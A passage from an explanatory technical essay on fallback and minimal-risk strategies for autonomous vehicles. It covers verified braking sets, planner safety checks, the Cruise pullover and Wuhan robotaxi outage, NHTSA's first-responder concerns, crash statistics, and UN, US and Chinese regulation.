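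The instantaneous constraint has therefore changed from "no collision now" to "no collision now that this car caused". *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact that Waymo's robotaxis had on public roads, along with those that simulations predicted if the test driver had not taken over. Nearly all of them involved an error by another road user, including the eight most severe. The cars never left the road or hit a fixed object. On these figures, the base controller worked well on the part of the problem that a single car can control, but the people inside could still be hurt in collisions the car could not prevent.

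### A verified fallback on recorded traffic

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, tested a braking fallback on recordings of real traffic at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. They removed one vehicle from each recording, and a learned policy drove in its place while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The policy chose among 63 manoeuvres, each of which combined a lane, a direction and an acceleration. Before each choice, a safety layer removed every manoeuvre that the car could not follow with a safe fallback.

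As a fallback, the car could either brake at up to 8 m/s² to a standstill or accelerate until it had cleared the junction and then brake. The designers included the second option because a car that stops halfway across a junction blocks other road users.

The safety layer made two checks. The lane check kept the car at a safe distance from the vehicles in its own lane and in any lane it wanted to enter. The junction check kept it out of any area that another vehicle could reach at the same time. The table gives the share of test runs in which the car reached its goal, followed by the share with a collision that it caused:

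| Checks in use | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.9%, 0% | 25.3%, 0% | 28.8%, 0% |
| Lane only | 75.8%, 1.9% | 54.6%, 4.6% | 71.2%, 2.4% |
| Junction only | 43.3%, 4.5% | 30.4%, 4.9% | 51.7%, 2.4% |
| Neither | 65.9%, 4.1% | 44.4%, 7.2% | 75.0%, 1.4% |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions in roughly 1,450 test runs, but it reached its goal in fewer than a third of them. With the lane check alone, it did better than the unprotected policy at two of the three junctions, probably because it had fewer bad options to learn about. The junction check reduced performance more. It did not account for traffic rules, so the car also waited for vehicles that had to give way to it. Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth junction because, without signs and traffic lights, the protected car mostly stood still there.

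Krasowski (2024) concludes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have to specify safety tightly, because otherwise they can verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction.

The count of zero collisions also has limits. The recordings contained no pedestrians or cyclists, the car knew every vehicle's exact position and speed, and the experimenters removed situations that began outside the safe set. They also did not count collisions that others caused, such as a vehicle running into the car from behind. This exclusion is reasonable in a replay, because the recorded drivers cannot brake for the car being tested. On a real road, a car that often stops unexpectedly would be hit from behind more often.

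*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) presents a related method that checks any planner's intended path and keeps a fallback ready. In recorded urban scenes, the method executed only safe paths, even when the planner did not account for other traffic. Its guarantee, called "legal safety", also covers only accidents the car would cause while others obey the traffic rules.

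### What happens when the check is only approximate

Combining several planners makes the car less likely to get stuck. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) ran a learned planner and a rule-based one side by side on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. A shared check rejected any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. The car took the better of the remaining paths, or braked in a straight line at 8 m/s² if none remained.

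Each planner alone, with its own built-in check, caused 25 collisions. Using both planners together caused 40 collisions without any check and 16 with the shared check. At least one planner's path failed the check on 0.70% of time steps, but both failed on 0.12%, so in most cases where one path failed, the other planner had an acceptable one and the car did not need to brake.

Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 remaining collisions. In five, the scenario began in a collision or just before an unavoidable one, which is the recoverable-start problem again. Five more involved obstacles that appeared or moved unreliably in the recorded data, and two were wrongly counted as the car's fault by the benchmark. The last four came from the forecast, which assumed that every vehicle keeps its present speed and direction, and from noise in the recorded positions.

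The check also has the same weakness as the short plans described earlier, because it looks only two seconds ahead and does not test whether the car could still stop afterwards. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within two seconds only if it is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) or less.

### Learned driving beside a classical system

Some production cars now use a similar pairing. The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs Nvidia software in which one AI system does the core driving, from sensor data to driving decisions. According to Nvidia, a parallel "classical safety stack" adds guardrails and redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. If the classical stack detects obstacles independently of the AI system, it offers the same protection as Synergistic Simplex, described earlier.

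Little is public about how the two systems share control. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in January 2026 that when confidence is low, the evaluator decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed).

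A switch based on confidence differs from one based on recoverability, because a network can be confident and wrong, for example when it mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky. Nvidia's evaluator may also check recoverability, but neither Huang's explanation nor the company's description establishes this. They also don't cover how long a handover takes or whether the classical system can handle every situation it might receive.

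The CLA's system is also "level 2", which means the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. The last base controller is therefore a person, with the weakness that the Air France crash exposed. Mercedes' chief executive described driving for more than an hour through fairly heavy traffic without interruption, and drives like that give a driver little practice at taking over.

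### Reaching a minimal risk condition

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs a fallback for when a sensor fails, the road is unfamiliar or the software cannot select an action. The standard fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in the lane, pulling over to the kerb or driving to a parking place. Stopping in the lane is quickest and needs the least working equipment. Pulling over leaves the car in a better place but takes longer, and the sensors and steering must work until it gets there.

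The safe set $S_0$ in the proof therefore depends on the location. A stationary car can stay in a parking bay for days, but in the middle lane of an urban motorway it satisfies the constraint "no collision now" but remains safe only as long as every approaching driver notices it. A driver approaching at 20 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² has to notice the car from more than 63 metres away.

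### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over to get out of traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving to the kerb is sensible after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car, the safe action was to stay where it was. The fallback worked as designed but relied on wrong information about the scene, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. That information did not include the person underneath, so no simulation of the pullover based on it could have revealed the danger.

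California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A rule that the car must always stay put after a collision would have protected this pedestrian, but it would also leave cars with minor damage stopped in fast traffic. The safe fallback depends on facts the car has to detect, often just after an impact that may have damaged its sensors.

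### Fleets that stop together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

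Remote workers are a hidden part of the fallback for self-driving cars. After investigating them, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to the federal regulator that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely. A remote worker can help a single car within seconds, but when a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help in the same minute, a staff sized for ordinary days cannot keep up.

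The stoppage in Wuhan was more abrupt. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the city's roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

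*Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors could be opened, but some passengers did not dare to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

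As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily (2026) thought the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, and compared the stop with the one in San Francisco. A column on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which set off the minimal-risk strategy. It also reports several rear-end collisions with the stationary cars. No official finding has confirmed that account.

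If it is right, each car did what its designers intended. The proof covers one car at a time, and stopping may be reasonable for one car that has lost its connection. But all the cars depended on the same cloud service, so they stopped together and blocked major roads. Engineers who verify a fallback for one vehicle also have to consider what happens if every vehicle in the fleet uses it within the same minute.

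Regulators reacted strongly. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China allowed robotaxi permits again in July, after suspending them for several months. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, at first mainly in outer districts with simpler traffic.

### Ambulances, fire engines and flares

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It calls these failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

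The letter names no company, but according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest fleet in the country. Leong (2026), *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. Fire officials in San Francisco described crews who could not leave their stations. First responders told regulators that the vehicles' performance was getting worse.

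Some of these failures are ordinary perception errors, such as driving past flares. A blocked ambulance is a harder case for the theory, because the robotaxi may have used its base controller correctly. It stopped when it met something it did not understand, hit nothing and waited for help. Every state it passed through satisfied the written constraint, even though it delayed an ambulance that a patient was waiting for.

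To address this failure, engineers would have to write down that the car must not block an emergency vehicle, and then find a base controller that can always obey that constraint. More brake testing would not uncover the problem. The new controller would have to keep the car moving, often through a confusing scene with people on foot, hoses on the ground and a police officer waving the car in an unusual direction. A controller that only stops the car is easier to verify because it has to interpret very little of the scene.

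### People behind a braking car

A sudden stop can also hurt people behind the car. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them. The motorcyclists had minor injuries, and Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles to update the software. Robotaxi passengers still report sudden stops, according to *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026).

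Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², and a human driver is following 20 metres (one second) behind. The human reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the car at a closing speed of about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. With a two-second gap, the human would have stopped just in time. The follower is usually at fault under both the law and RSS. If the self-driving car braked for a real pedestrian, the risk to the follower was probably worth taking. If it braked for a shadow, the base controller caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened.

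A filter that assumes braking carries no risk will brake on weak evidence of a hazard. Designers could make it account for the gap to the vehicle behind when that evidence is uncertain, but the simple safety proof would no longer apply, because the car would sometimes delay braking.

### What the crash statistics count

Despite these incidents, the available comparisons with human drivers strongly favour Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The data come from outside the company, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is only partly independent.

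Waymo's own comparison covers 127 million miles up to September 2025 and shows about 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. It counts crashes regardless of who was to blame, whereas Swiss Re counted liability claims, which mostly arise when the insured party is responsible. A reduction in both suggests that the cars cause fewer crashes and also avoid many that others would have caused, which is more than RSS guarantees.

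The evidence on deaths is still thin. In the United States, road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would cause only one or two deaths over Waymo's distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that proving a thousandfold improvement on human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's figures also cover only its own cars in the cities where it operates, so they are not evidence that another company's fallback is safe.

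Crash statistics count only crashes. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes or strands its passengers on an elevated road still adds miles without a collision, which slightly improves its record. Waymo's cars can therefore injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still obstruct emergency crews often enough to draw a warning from the regulator. The problem may grow with the fleet. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they aren't prepared to handle.

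### How regulators define the fallback

The oldest detailed rule is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a person sits ready at the wheel. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no sooner than ten seconds after its first request. The car switches on its hazard lights and should normally slow at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. The limit protects the traffic behind, which the braking filter in the proof ignores.

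The regulation also sets out which cut-ins the car has to survive. If a slower vehicle moves into its lane at a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 m/s cut in 15 metres ahead of one travelling at 20 m/s, which leaves 1.5 seconds. The formula gives 1.18 seconds, so the collision counts as avoidable. At 10 metres, only one second remains and the rule no longer demands that the car avoid it. Like RSS, the regulation writes down what the car may assume about other drivers. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation that also covers vehicles without a driver.

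American states have focused on what happens after the stop. Texas requires companies that run driverless cars commercially to certify that the cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, new regulations also require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight.

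A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue traffic violation notices to the company behind a driverless car. The car must have a voice link that connects emergency crews to a remote operator. Officials can also send out an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Stopping inside the boundary therefore no longer counts as safe, and the fallback must now include a way to drive out.

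In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA announces that it is working on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on the first major federal safety guidance since 2017.

A car that has lost its connection, as the cars in Wuhan may have, cannot receive an order to leave. China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, covers this case. According to the Ifeng column, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must choose a reasonable course of action rather than leave the problem to remote staff.
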